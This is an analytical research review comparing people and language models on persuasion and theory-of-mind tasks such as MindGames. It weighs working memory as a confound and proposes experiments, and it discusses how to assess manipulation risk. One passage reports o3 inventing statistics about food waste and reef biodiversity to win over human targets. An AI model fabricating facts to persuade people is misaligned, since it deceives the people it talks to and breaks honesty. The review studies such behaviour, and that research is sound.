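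Extra reasoning can also change which questions a model gets wrong without making it more accurate overall. On another of the benchmarks, a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories, raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on false beliefs from 62.5 to 99.5 per cent. Its score on true beliefs fell from 65.5 to 28.5 per cent, so its average stayed at 64 per cent. The model had become much more likely to answer that a character was mistaken. If the extra reasoning had worked like additional memory, it should have helped the model follow both kinds of story.

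## Does the pattern hold with human targets and in other tasks?

People's lead in HIDDEN disappeared when Moore and colleagues replaced the rational bot with human targets. In the two further experiments of their 2026 paper, o3 won more often than human persuaders in both conditions, though not always by a reliable margin. Other researchers have found that models can beat people at creating beliefs in simulated characters and at changing opinions in typed conversation. A memory limit could explain some of people's errors with the simulated characters, but it explains the conversation results poorly, because the AI lost its lead once researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as people do.

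### Persuading people instead of a bot

In the second experiment, a human target replaced the bot. The target received instructions on which attributes to like, dislike or feel indifferent about, and a list of some of the proposals' effects. Targets earned a dollar for choosing the proposal that best fit those values.

In the third experiment, targets used their own values. They first reported in a survey whether they wanted each attribute to increase, stay the same or decrease, and persuaders in the REVEALED condition saw their answers. A persuader could now also win by changing what the target cared about.

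| Target's values and condition | Human persuaders | o3 | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned, HIDDEN | 34% of 44 games | 51% of 43 games | 0.103 |
| Assigned, REVEALED | 35% of 62 games | 66% of 35 games | 0.005 |
| Own, HIDDEN | 37% of 57 games | 43% of 23 games | 0.582 |
| Own, REVEALED | 54% of 48 games | 94% of 18 games | 0.013 |

Only the differences in REVEALED are statistically significant. In HIDDEN, the samples are too small to show that people and o3 were equally good. With assigned values, for example, a simple 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from a human lead of 3 points to an o3 lead of 38.

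The samples are small because the researchers counted a game only if the target's first choice, before any messages, matched the one the bot would have made with the same values and information. This rule removed 182 of the 366 completed games in the second experiment and 224 of 370 in the third. It removed the largest share, 78 per cent, from o3's REVEALED games against targets with their own values. o3 won 17 of the remaining 18, which gives a plausible range of about 74 to 99 per cent for its win rate. Each target played up to five games, so those 18 could have come from as few as four people.

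The rule for excluding games affects which results are significant. After a correction for testing seven hypotheses, o3's REVEALED lead in the third experiment narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). When the researchers put the excluded games back, that lead became highly significant, and o3's lead in HIDDEN became significant (p = 0.028 after correction). But the restored games may include targets who already favoured the persuader's proposal, which would make them a worse test of persuasion. Under either rule, people did not beat o3 in any of the four comparisons.

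### Why did o3 do so much better against people?

o3's success in HIDDEN rose from 6 per cent against the bot to 51 per cent against people with assigned values, while human persuaders improved only from 29 to 34 per cent. Moore and colleagues explain this partly by the way people talk. Unlike the bot, a human target may volunteer information, for instance by asking which option does most for the environment. Persuaders therefore had less need to ask. Human persuaders made 1.6 appeals per HIDDEN game in the second experiment, down from 6.1 against the bot, and o3 made 0.4, down from 4.7. Targets still revealed about as much of what they knew.

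On this account, helpful targets do most of the elicitation, which makes HIDDEN more like REVEALED. That leaves the computation, which the researchers think limits people more than o3. A memory limit could plausibly make it harder.

However, another of the paper's analyses suggests that neither side won mainly by computation. The researchers took the facts that persuaders had disclosed to human targets and worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing them. For the second experiment, the results were:

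| Persuader and condition | Won against people | Would have won against the bot |
|---|---|---|
| People, HIDDEN | 34% | 2% |
| People, REVEALED | 35% | 0% |
| o3, HIDDEN | 51% | 2% |
| o3, REVEALED | 66% | 17% |

Altogether, persuaders won 82 of the 184 games, but their disclosures would have won only about 8 against the bot. If they had learned what the targets wanted and then chosen the right facts, the bot would have switched too. In HIDDEN, better computation can't explain o3's lead, because its disclosures would have done no better than people's against the bot. In REVEALED, o3's win rate was 31 percentage points higher than people's but would have been only 17 points higher against the bot, so better selection of facts might account for about half of its lead. The third experiment had a similar gap. Across both conditions, people won 45 per cent of games and would have won 4 per cent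 against the bot, while o3 won 66 per cent and would have won 12 per cent.

Some of the difference comes from ties, where proposals are equally good on the information disclosed. The bot keeps its earlier choice in a tie, but a person may go along with the persuader because they lose nothing by doing so. In 20 per cent of games in the second experiment, the target and the bot would have chosen different proposals that were tied.

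In another 19 per cent, the target's choice was better than the bot's would have been, judged by all nine effects. The researchers conclude that o3's wins did not depend on human error, but the design of the game weakens that conclusion. In the worked example earlier, proposal A is worth two points with full information and proposal C is worth one, so a target who moved from C to A for a bad reason would still be better off. The comparison shows that persuasion did the targets little harm, but it doesn't show that they reasoned well.

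The published conversations show some other ways of winning. In a HIDDEN game about school lunches, the target preferred proposal A because it improved animal welfare and gave students more choice. o3 replied that the extra options would waste 15 to 20 per cent of the food and that studies had found children choose less healthily when they have too many options. The target eventually accepted proposal B. In an ocean-energy game, a target said ocean health mattered most, and o3 answered that reefs around B's turbines would raise local biodiversity by more than 20 per cent.

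o3 had made these details up. Human persuaders also went beyond the facts they had. One told a target who was worried about the safety of language models that errors could be fixed later, and the target came round. The bot would have ignored all of these arguments.

o3 also wrote more. Within the same character limit, it averaged about 41 words per message in HIDDEN games of the second experiment and people averaged 16. When the researchers adjusted statistically for message length and number of disclosures, o3 kept its lead in that experiment. The adjustment has to extrapolate a long way, though, because o3's messages were nearly three times as long as people's.

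These experiments therefore reveal little about people's memory limits. They show that a persuader can often win over a person without doing the planning that MindGames was built to measure, and that planning is the part of the game most likely to strain memory.

### Creating beliefs without conversation

A task with no persuasive talk rules out rhetoric as an explanation. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the false-belief task so that the player has to create the belief. For example, the goal might be for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The player can take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Olivia doesn't see the last move, so she still believes the laptop is in the break room.

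Characters go wherever the player sends them and believe only what they observe. Some goals involve a belief about another character's belief, and harder tasks combine two or three goals that must all be met at the end. The researchers tested six models on 600 tasks (120 sets of goals, each in five settings). Forty people did 15 tasks each, so each task had one human attempt.

| Player | Tasks with a false belief | Tasks with only true beliefs |
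|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 88% |
| People | 55% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | under 1% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 86% |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was the only model to outperform people, and it did so only on false beliefs. Creating true beliefs evidently requires little planning, since the two oldest models did it about as well as GPT-5. All the characters and objects start in the same room, where everyone sees everything that happens.

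To help people, the screen showed the goals, a map of the rooms and a log of their actions, and let them drag characters and objects. Slater and colleagues included the log to match the record that models had in their context windows. They had first tried a text-only version close to the one the models used, but people did unexpectedly badly, so the researchers, who suspected that the format was unfamiliar, added the map. If they had kept the first version, GPT-5's lead would probably have been larger, for reasons unrelated to theory of mind.

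With these aids, players had little to remember, but they still had to work out what each character had seen and plan the moves in the right order, because moving an object too early could give the truth away. Scores fell as the number of goals grew, and Slater and colleagues suggest that working memory may explain the drop for people. They compare this to how models can lose accuracy when retrieving facts from longer contexts. But each extra goal also adds steps, and therefore more chances for mistakes.

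The difference between true and false beliefs is more informative. Both kinds of task contained about two goals on average, but people's success was about 35 points lower on false-belief tasks, compared with 8 points lower for GPT-5. The number of goals therefore can't explain why false beliefs were so much harder for people. People may have struggled to keep the real situation separate from each character's view of it, especially since the false-belief tasks more often involved beliefs about beliefs.

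These people probably knew a method, because the researchers had sent away anyone who could not create two simple false beliefs before the main task. Their later errors probably came from applying the method to harder cases. GPT-5 could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning before every action, whereas people had one attempt per task and about 50 minutes for the whole session. A limit on manipulating information in memory is therefore a more plausible explanation here than in MindGames, although carelessness or time pressure could produce the same errors. The researchers did not vary the memory load to test this.

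Slater and colleagues also gave the models a version in which they answered questions about characters' beliefs instead of acting to create them. On false-belief tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84 per cent when answering questions but 34 per cent when acting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81 and 48 per cent. GPT-5 did about equally well on both, with 77 per cent on the questions and 80 per cent when acting, which is strong evidence against a general claim that language models lack planning theory of mind.

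But the task tests only part of that ability. The characters have no desires, and the player sees everything and never has to ask a question. The task resembles REVEALED more than HIDDEN, and the result is similar, with the best model ahead when the problem is mainly computational.

The researchers also describe people as more consistent than GPT-5 across settings such as a hotel and a hospital, but this evidence is weaker. GPT-5's success rate on false beliefs had a variance of 0.0017 across the five settings, and with 88 tasks in each, chance alone could produce a variance of about that size.

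### Debate champions and canvassers

Writing a lot quickly also gives a persuader an advantage in conversation, and it has little to do with understanding minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a typed chat with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat.

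The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion by 6.0 points more than they did. In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's lead fell to 4.1 points, although the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

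The first study did not equalise speed or length. The second added a version of the AI with limits on both:

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Lead of the unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points |
| Limited AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points |
| Unlimited AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The limited AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

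Instructions alone did not hold the models to the right length, so the researchers corrected the target each day. If E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the sample already collected, the next target is:

(E − pM) / (1 − p)

For example, if the intended average was 51 words and a model had averaged 57 halfway through, its target for the rest would be 45.

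The limited AI kept its memory advantage and everything it had learned in training, and the delay did not restrict how it composed a reply. If better memory had given it a large advantage in choosing what to say, it should have stayed ahead of the debaters.

The AI wrote more than the coached debaters but was only about as persuasive. Its conversations averaged 6.4 turns compared with their 4.7, which works out to about 350 words compared with 280. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation, while the debaters' reported gains from coaching imply that they made fewer than five. However, the researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information. A different strategy might have suited short messages better, in which case the limits put the AI at a disadvantage as well as matching it to people.

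Hackenburg and colleagues think that the unlimited AI won because it could make so many claims. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. But the limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters without being more persuasive, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

Understanding the other person may have mattered little in these chats. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

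The chat format also made things harder for people. They could not type while waiting for a reply, and nobody could copy and paste, so debaters had to retype anything they had prepared. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), a study of deception in the hidden-role game Mafia, notes that strict turn-taking may benefit language models and differs from normal human communication.

The ban on pasting was meant to keep out AI-written text, which is a reasonable concern. In one published game from the third experiment by Moore and colleagues, the human persuader's polished slogans read much like o3's messages. If some of their participants used a chatbot, the human scores partly measure AI performance.

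Nineteen professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did no better than the debaters, changing opinions by 5.9 points less than the AI. In a final study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The researchers did not limit how fast or how much the AI wrote in either study, so it is unclear from these results how much of the gap came from the volume of text.

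An earlier contest shows why limiting the AI during the conversation is better than adjusting the results afterwards. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders tried to steer people towards particular quiz answers. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5 per cent of the time and the human persuader's 59.9 per cent. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. The human persuaders were also not allowed to search the web, so they had to argue from what they already knew.

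When Liu and colleagues adjusted for five features of the persuaders' language together, Claude's use of extreme words such as "completely" reliably explained its advantage, but the number of words no longer did. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that their AI was more persuasive than people even though it used fewer extreme words. The effects of features that vary together are hard to separate after an experiment, so the experiment that directly changed speed and length is better evidence about their combined effect.

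### Asking questions in Battleship

None of these contests tests elicitation as strictly as HIDDEN does. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison, using a version of the board game Battleship adapted for two players. The Captain has to find hidden ships and can fire at a square or ask a yes-or-no question. The Spotter sees the whole board and answers. Forty-two people played 126 games, and the researchers had language models play too.

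They scored each question by how much its answer should reduce the Captain's uncertainty. If the Spotter never makes mistakes and the answer will be "yes" with probability p, the expected gain in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A question gives one bit of information if it divides the possible boards in half, and none if its answer is already certain. By the same reasoning, "What do you like and dislike?" is an excellent opening question in MindGames, because it has 27 possible answers (three possible attitudes to each of three attributes).

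GPT-4o wasted 14.6 per cent of its questions on things that were already certain, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout wasted 18.5 per cent. The researchers then added a program that kept a sample of the boards still consistent with the answers and used that sample to choose questions and shots. Llama 4 Scout's win rate against people rose from 8 to 82 per cent. The program did calculations as well as keeping records, so the improvement cannot be credited to extra memory alone.

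Ships have no beliefs or desires, so these failures support the idea that some models are poor at gathering information in general, not just at asking about minds. But GPT-5 matched or exceeded the average person at Battleship without the program, so o3's poor questioning in MindGames is not a reliable guide to later models, at least when the rules list asking a question as a possible move, as they did in the menu version of MindGames.

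## Should a fair comparison remove the memory difference?

Whether to remove the memory difference depends on what the comparison is for. A test of whether a model will out-persuade a person should keep the model's memory advantage, because the model will have it outside the laboratory too. If the aim is to find out which reasons better about minds, the advantage should be removed where possible, but removing too much would also remove part of the reasoning the test should measure.

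### The case for removing it

Babies know that things fall, but poor control of their hands hides this competence. They drop their toys as if they had no idea, yet when psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float, they stared longer than at objects resting on a support, as though the floating surprised them. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, counts limited working memory among the constraints that can hide competence in this way. For example, English speakers lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses, even though they know all the grammar it uses.

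Firestone wants researchers to consider such constraints before they treat a difference in behaviour between people and machines as a difference in ability. For example, a photograph of a cat can be altered so slightly that people see no change, but image-recognition software takes the cat for a dog. Some researchers saw this as evidence that people and machines process images in very different ways. Another team then designed alterations to fool software that viewed the pictures through a simulated human retina. These alterations gave the cats visibly doglike features, and people who saw the pictures briefly also took the cats for dogs, so at least part of the original difference had come from the eye.

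*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) separates a task's auxiliary demands from its difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder but only require more arithmetic, whereas turning the sums into word problems also requires reading. Hu and Frank gave 13 language models more and less demanding versions of the same tests. To see whether a model could recognise a grammatical sentence, for example, they either asked it which of two sentences was better or checked which one it gave the higher probability. Models generally did worse when asked, and for three of the four abilities tested, the more demanding version lowered smaller models' performance significantly more than larger models'. The same demand can therefore lower one participant's score much more than another's. Moore and colleagues suspect that the auxiliary demands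 in MindGames affected people more than models in this way.

Unequal preparation can distort a comparison too. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When another researcher, Lampinen, gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

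In all these cases the principle was a reason not to draw hasty conclusions from machines' failures, but in MindGames it applies to people's failures. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that has to answer without written reasoning to a student who can't solve a problem in their head but can with pen and paper. If being unable to write out its reasoning excuses the model, it should also excuse a person who has to plan in their head how to persuade someone.

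The same task can place different demands on people and models. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over letter puzzles that use a scrambled alphabet. Critics took models' poor scores as a sign of weak reasoning by analogy. Defenders replied that the puzzles required counting letter positions, which the models did badly without running code. People also had to keep track of positions, but they could look back at the alphabet. Adding up the target's likes and dislikes in MindGames may be the reverse case, a step that has little to do with minds and is harder for people than for reasoning models.

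A researcher who applies this principle to MindGames should apply it to both people and models. Moore and colleagues defend their HIDDEN result by pointing out that people and models had "the exact same instructions". But people had a lifetime of talking to others whose wishes they did not know, and they could learn from one game to the next. After seeing an example game, o1-preview won HIDDEN games at about twice the human rate. People never saw the example, so that comparison is not fair either. Still, correcting for people's memory in REVEALED but not for the model's lack of preparation in HIDDEN favours people.

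### The case against removing it

An auxiliary demand has to be separate from the ability a test measures, and working memory may not be separate from theory of mind. To understand that Sally is mistaken, someone has to keep two locations for the marble apart and attach the right one to Sally. In their study of older adults, Cho and Cohen list steps like this among the processes specific to theory of mind, including binding a person, an attitude such as believing, and the content of the belief, and keeping that belief separate from one's own view of the world. But Oberauer's work on word lists suggests that working memory specifically limits bindings. If both are right, some of the memory load in MindGames is part of theory of mind, and a test without that load would measure less of the ability.

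Scarce memory may also have shaped how people think about one another. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths argued in 2020 that limits on people's time, computation and communication explain much of what human intelligence is like. A persuader who can't work through every combination of facts has good reason to ask a question, disclose one fact and see how the other person responds.

There is some evidence that people economise in this way. They asked the rational bot far more questions than they asked human targets, who volunteered more information. Moore and colleagues suggest that people save explicit reasoning about mental states for situations that require it, because it takes effort, although they also consider that persuasion may call for other strategies. If effort is the reason, people with unlimited memory might play differently, and a score corrected for memory would not describe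 real people.

Such a correction could also set the human standard too high. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for this mistake, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. If researchers assume, without measuring it, that people with better memory would have won 70 per cent of their REVEALED games instead of 22, they are comparing the model with a hypothetical human score.

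The comparison with language offers a good reply to the argument from scarcity, because something can shape an ability without being part of it. Limited memory may well have influenced how people build sentences, but linguists still distinguish knowing a grammar from coping with a long sentence. The reply is less convincing for theory of mind. Linguists can describe grammatical rules without mentioning memory, but psychologists have no agreed description of theory of mind that separates the ability from its memory demands.

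Even without such a description, some cases are clear. Suppose researchers could give a persuader any of these aids:

| Aid | What it does for the persuader |
|---|---|
| A list of the proposals' effects | Stores facts about the proposals |
| A chart of what the target knows and wants | Stores another person's perspective |
| A program that predicts the target's choice after any disclosure | Works out how information will change that person's choice |

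The list is a fair aid because remembering that proposal B raises public trust is not social reasoning, but the program is unfair because it does the planning that the game should test. The chart is disputed. In REVEALED, the panel already provides it, so the remaining working memory load comes mostly from working out what each disclosure would do. The arithmetic in that work is auxiliary, but the rest is hard to separate from planning theory of mind.

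### Matching answers or matching methods

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement about models to an ambiguity. Some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others ask whether it reaches them by the same computations. A table of stored products, for example, gives the same answers as multiplication without multiplying anything. Hu and colleagues favour testing the computations, with as few auxiliary demands as possible.

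They also warn that trick questions designed to expose shallow methods tend to add such demands, for people as well as models. In one false-belief story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". When researchers made the bag transparent, models often failed to take this into account. People also did worse on altered stories like this one than on the originals, although they still did better than the models.

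Millière and Rathkopf argue that an interest in methods can turn into "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that any method unlike the human one lacks generality. A model with a general procedure for addition can add, even if people use a different procedure. They think human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but that a model can be competent without copying them. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, go further and question whether researchers should evaluate models on benchmarks originally meant for people. That criticism applies less to MindGames than to the Sally-Anne test, because Moore and colleagues designed the game for both adults and models.

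The standard affects how to interpret o1-preview's REVEALED wins. Suppose the model won by disclosing every fact that helped its proposal and withholding the rest. That rule works in every MindGames game, so by Millière and Rathkopf's standard it would count as real competence at this task. A researcher looking for human-like computation would first want to know whether people who win use the same rule, which the scores don't show.

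### Three questions a comparison can ask

**Who does better as things stand?** Answering this doesn't require correcting for the memory difference. Each side should have whatever it would normally have, which for people may include notes and time to think. The main MindGames experiments cover only a scripted target and models from 2024 and early 2025. The scripted target volunteers nothing and ignores all rhetoric. Few people ever have to persuade someone like that, so the games against human targets are a better guide to ordinary persuasion. People did not beat o3 in any of those games.

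If the question is who has the greater social ability, the auxiliary demands must be equal, or at least must not favour the winner. Firestone describes a visual comparison that meets this condition. People needed six examples to learn to judge whether two shapes were the same, while the best image-recognition network was still not reliably above chance after a million. Human limitations could not explain the gap, because people were ahead. Both sides had the same two possible answers, and nothing suggested that the simple images favoured people. Firestone therefore accepts that these networks lacked something people have.

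Memory also doesn't explain people's lead in HIDDEN, since the models had the advantage in memory and still lost. But o1-preview did much better when it was given a list of moves to choose from, so the lead shows only that people were better at thinking of the questions unprompted and acting on the answers.

o1-preview's lead in REVEALED fails the check on memory, because the model had more room for intermediate results. That makes the size of the lead a poor measure of social ability, but it does not put people ahead. Even the larger of the memory effects estimated earlier would leave people's win rate well below the model's.

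**Do people and models work in the same way?** Average scores can't answer this, because two players with the same average may win different games. It is more informative to ask whether they win and lose the same games more often than chance would predict. If their win rates are p and q and their results are unrelated, they will have the same result in this share of games:

A₀ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

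If they actually have the same result in a share A, their agreement beyond chance is:

κ = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In REVEALED, people won 22 per cent of games and o1-preview won 78 per cent, so A₀ is 0.34. Even if o1-preview won every game that people won, the two would agree in only 44 per cent of games and κ would be 0.15, because their win rates are too far apart for this measure to detect much similarity. The comparison would be more useful in HIDDEN, where the rates are 29 and 18 per cent and κ could reach 0.70. People and models played games drawn from the same 100 sets of facts, and the data are public. But with about 200 human games per condition, each set would have only about two human attempts.

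The kinds of mistake that people and o1-preview made already suggest a difference between them. o1-preview gave away too much far more often in HIDDEN than in REVEALED, while people did so at similar rates in both conditions. The model apparently made this mistake because it did not know what the target wanted, but people made it even when the panel showed this information. People and the model may have planned differently, or people may have reasoned much as the model did but lost track of the facts or misunderstood the rules. Comparing errors does not avoid the memory problem, because a memory load can change which errors people make.

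### What this means for assessing manipulation risk

Suppose a chatbot talks someone into a bad investment, partly because it can bring up every worry the person has mentioned. The person loses the money whether the chatbot succeeded through memory or through insight. Correcting for its memory would understate the risk, because memory helps it persuade people in real use. An estimate of that risk should therefore use o3's uncorrected lead over human persuaders in the games against human targets. Hu and colleagues recommend "pure" tests for scientific purposes, but they similarly accept that developers may want the strictest tests, complications included, for applications that could harm users.

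The uncorrected score is misleading as a measure of how well the model understands people. Moore and colleagues argue that effective persuasion is not evidence of advanced theory of mind, and that high scores on persuasion tests may reveal more about how easily people are influenced than about the model's theory of mind. Their 2025 paper notes that language models already work as educators, therapists and companions. A therapist has to find out what a client believes and wants. A model that does well when a panel supplies this information may still fail to ask for it, as o1-preview usually did. People who overestimate the model's understanding could trust it with work it does badly.

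The harm manipulation has already done is the same whether or not the model understands the person it manipulated, but preventing further harm requires knowing what makes the model persuasive. If it persuades through the speed and volume of its writing, limiting those should help, as it did in the debating study by Hackenburg and colleagues. If it persuades by using what it knows about a person, restricting its access to personal information may help more.

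The third experiment in the follow-up hints that personal information matters. Against targets with their own values, o3 won more than twice as often when it could see their survey answers. But the samples were small, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their rule for excluding games. If the effect is real, memory could also make up for poor elicitation. A chatbot that has kept notes on a user's earlier conversations starts closer to REVEALED than to HIDDEN, even if it never asks a question. An assessment that tests the model only on strangers would not measure this benefit.

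The risk may also depend on the listener. Moore and colleagues use a theory that people either examine a message carefully or respond to superficial cues. They predict that people may out-persuade models like o3 when the listener thinks carefully, because arguments tailored to that listener's beliefs should then matter more. They have not tested this. If they are right, a model that persuades inattentive listeners better than people do would not keep that lead with attentive ones, and the size of its memory advantage alone would not predict whom it could manipulate.

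## How can an experiment separate memory from social reasoning?

Everyone who played MindGames faced much the same memory load, so the scores cannot show how much the load affected performance. To find out, researchers would have to vary the load in both the REVEALED and HIDDEN conditions without changing the target's beliefs and desires.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with tests that ask questions about pictures. Its 153 participants saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either only after the picture or both before and after it. Their accuracy ranged from 66.9 per cent in the hardest combination to 81.0 per cent in the easiest. Of 20 models given the same questions, 13 were more accurate than people in the hardest combination, but only 6 were in the easiest. If memory load matters as much in MindGames,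 changing it could also change whether people or models score higher.

### Memory support and added load for people

The experiment would randomly assign people to REVEALED or HIDDEN and, within each, to one version of the game. One version would be the original, and others would provide notes, a table or a calculator, or give players something extra to remember. All versions should run over the same period, unlike the two original conditions.

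The simplest memory aid is an empty box next to the conversation where people can take notes. If scores did not improve, that might be because people left the box empty or had been taking notes on paper all along. The researchers would have to save what people wrote in the box and ask whether they used paper.

A table that fills in automatically avoids this problem. It would show the nine effects in a grid, mark the ones the target knows, and add the target's likes and dislikes as the target states them. But in HIDDEN, blank spaces labelled "likes" and "dislikes" would remind players to ask, much as the menu reminded o1-preview. The table should start without those labels and add each label only after the target has given that kind of information.

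With the calculator, players enter what they think the target likes and which facts they might disclose, and see the total for each proposal. They no longer have to do the arithmetic or keep track of most of the intermediate results. But they can also try combinations of facts until their proposal comes first, without making the predictions that the game should test. A high score with the calculator would therefore show that computation had been the obstacle, but not that people were good at social reasoning.

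The calculator could also help measure elicitation. Dividing people's HIDDEN score by their REVEALED score gave an impossible result earlier, partly because the REVEALED score seemed a poor measure of how well they computed. Suppose people with the calculator won 80 per cent of games in REVEALED and 48 per cent in HIDDEN. If they used it equally well in both, they would have found out what they needed in about 60 per cent of HIDDEN games.

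A memory aid can also produce a misleading result without anyone noticing. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) compared people with an image classifier at learning a new kind of object from one example. Participants studied five examples each of five kinds of computer-generated object, then one example of a sixth kind. To reduce the load on memory, the test screens included a blurred reminder of every kind. On easy trials, people were about as accurate on the sixth kind as on the others (96 and 95 per cent), whereas the classifier's accuracy fell from 93 per cent on the others to 54 per cent on the sixth.

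Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that people may have compared each object directly with the reminders, although the instructions told them not to rely on these. Anyone who did so had one picture of each kind for comparison, so the number of examples they had studied would hardly matter. The reminders could therefore have produced the result that made people look better than the classifier.

The researchers could add load by having players memorise a string of letters before writing each message and type it back afterwards. A comparison group would memorise one letter, so that both groups had the same interruptions. People at home could write the letters down, so this version needs a laboratory or a video call, which makes it the most expensive. Like the earlier load studies, it would also provide less evidence than the aids about whether people would win more with less to remember.

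As an easy further check, experimenters could hide the conversation after the last message and ask players what the target liked and disliked. Players who lost but answered correctly probably did not lose because they had forgotten the target's preferences. The question must come at the end because asking it during the game would tell players what to find out.

### Limits on models

Researchers could cap how much reasoning a model writes before each message. DeepSeek-R1 is a good candidate because its public weights let researchers stop its reasoning at a chosen length and make it answer. The cap should not include the message, or the model may reach the cap before answering. A cap also reduces the number of reasoning steps the model can take, so a lower score would not show that memory was responsible.

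A version that limits only storage would let the model reason at any length but show it only the last few hundred tokens of its reasoning. The model could still take many steps, but it would lose early results unless it copied them forward. Models may not have been trained to work this way, so some of the drop in performance could come from unfamiliarity. Testing several lengths of visible text would help, because a sharp drop at even the mildest limit would suggest that the format was the problem.

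In their follow-up, Moore and colleagues gave o3 only the messages from the current conversation. Another version of the experiment could also give it its own reasoning from earlier turns. If o3 was losing because it forgot its plan, this should raise its score.

The last change is to show the model only the rules, the proposals and the latest exchange. People could play this version too. It would be a harsh test for both people and the model, because a persuader who forgot the target's answer would have to use one of eight messages to ask again.

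A smaller game would reduce the memory load on people and models without giving either an aid. With two attributes instead of three, there are six effects to follow instead of nine. If the target still lacked four of them, there would be ten pieces of information instead of seventeen. By the earlier formula, adjusted for six facts, random disclosure would win at most about 8.5 per cent of games, compared with 7.5 per cent in the full game. But the smaller game also needs less computation, so better scores would not show whether memory or computation had been the difficulty.

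### What each explanation predicts

People might lose in REVEALED for several reasons, and the versions should affect each reason differently. The next table includes two more versions. One shows people the example game that Moore and colleagues gave to models, and the other replaces the target with a machine.

| Why people lose in REVEALED | Table | Calculator | Added load | Example game | Machine |
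|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They forget facts | Large gain | Little more than the table | Loss | Small gain | No change |
| They lose track of intermediate results | Small gain | Large gain | Loss | Some gain | No change |
| They never find a method that works | Small gain | Some gain | Little change | Large gain | No change |
| They reason poorly about the target's mind | Small gain | Large gain | Little change | Some gain | Gain |

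The calculator helps both someone who loses track of totals and someone who misunderstands the target, so distinguishing them also requires the machine and the added load.

Added load could also stop people from finding a method, which would make the third explanation look like the second. To prevent this, the load could begin only in the third game, when some players will already have a method. If those players' scores then fell, the load must have interfered with their use of it.

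The earlier results suggest that a tight cap on reasoning would lower models' REVEALED scores towards GPT-4o's score of 20 per cent or less. If a model loses in HIDDEN because it rarely asks questions, giving it more memory should raise its HIDDEN score very little.

### The same arithmetic without a mind

Moore and colleagues have already written most of the machine version, the one with the automated screening system, but they have given it only to models. Its three attributes are metals that a scientist's experiments use or produce. The researchers note that people could, in principle, play it too.

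This version keeps the nine effects, the missing facts and the addition. If people won 22 per cent of games against both the target with a mind and the machine, their difficulty would have little to do with minds. If they won more against the machine, something about reasoning from another's point of view would be making the original harder. Memory for the facts could not explain the difference, because both versions have the same number of facts.

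The existing wording still refers to a mental state, because the player reads that the system "may want to maximize or minimize" an attribute. People readily treat machines as if they had wishes, especially when the machines answer in sentences. A stricter version would replace the conversation with buttons for loading facts and a panel of dials, each set to add, subtract or ignore one metal.

Buttons would create another problem, because the original game has none. To keep the comparison fair, the version with a mind would need them too, but then it would resemble the menu game and no longer test whether players think to ask. The dials are therefore best for studying computation in REVEALED. The conversational version is better for HIDDEN, even though people may treat the machine as a person.

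People also have far more practice at guessing what others want than at working out what a screening system will approve. They might score lower against the machine because it is unfamiliar, so players should practise with both versions first.

### Measuring each player's memory

Each player would also take a working-memory test before the first game. It should require both storage and manipulation, for example by having people remember letters while checking sums. Repeating a list of digits would test little besides storage, which matters less in MindGames because most of the facts stay on the screen.

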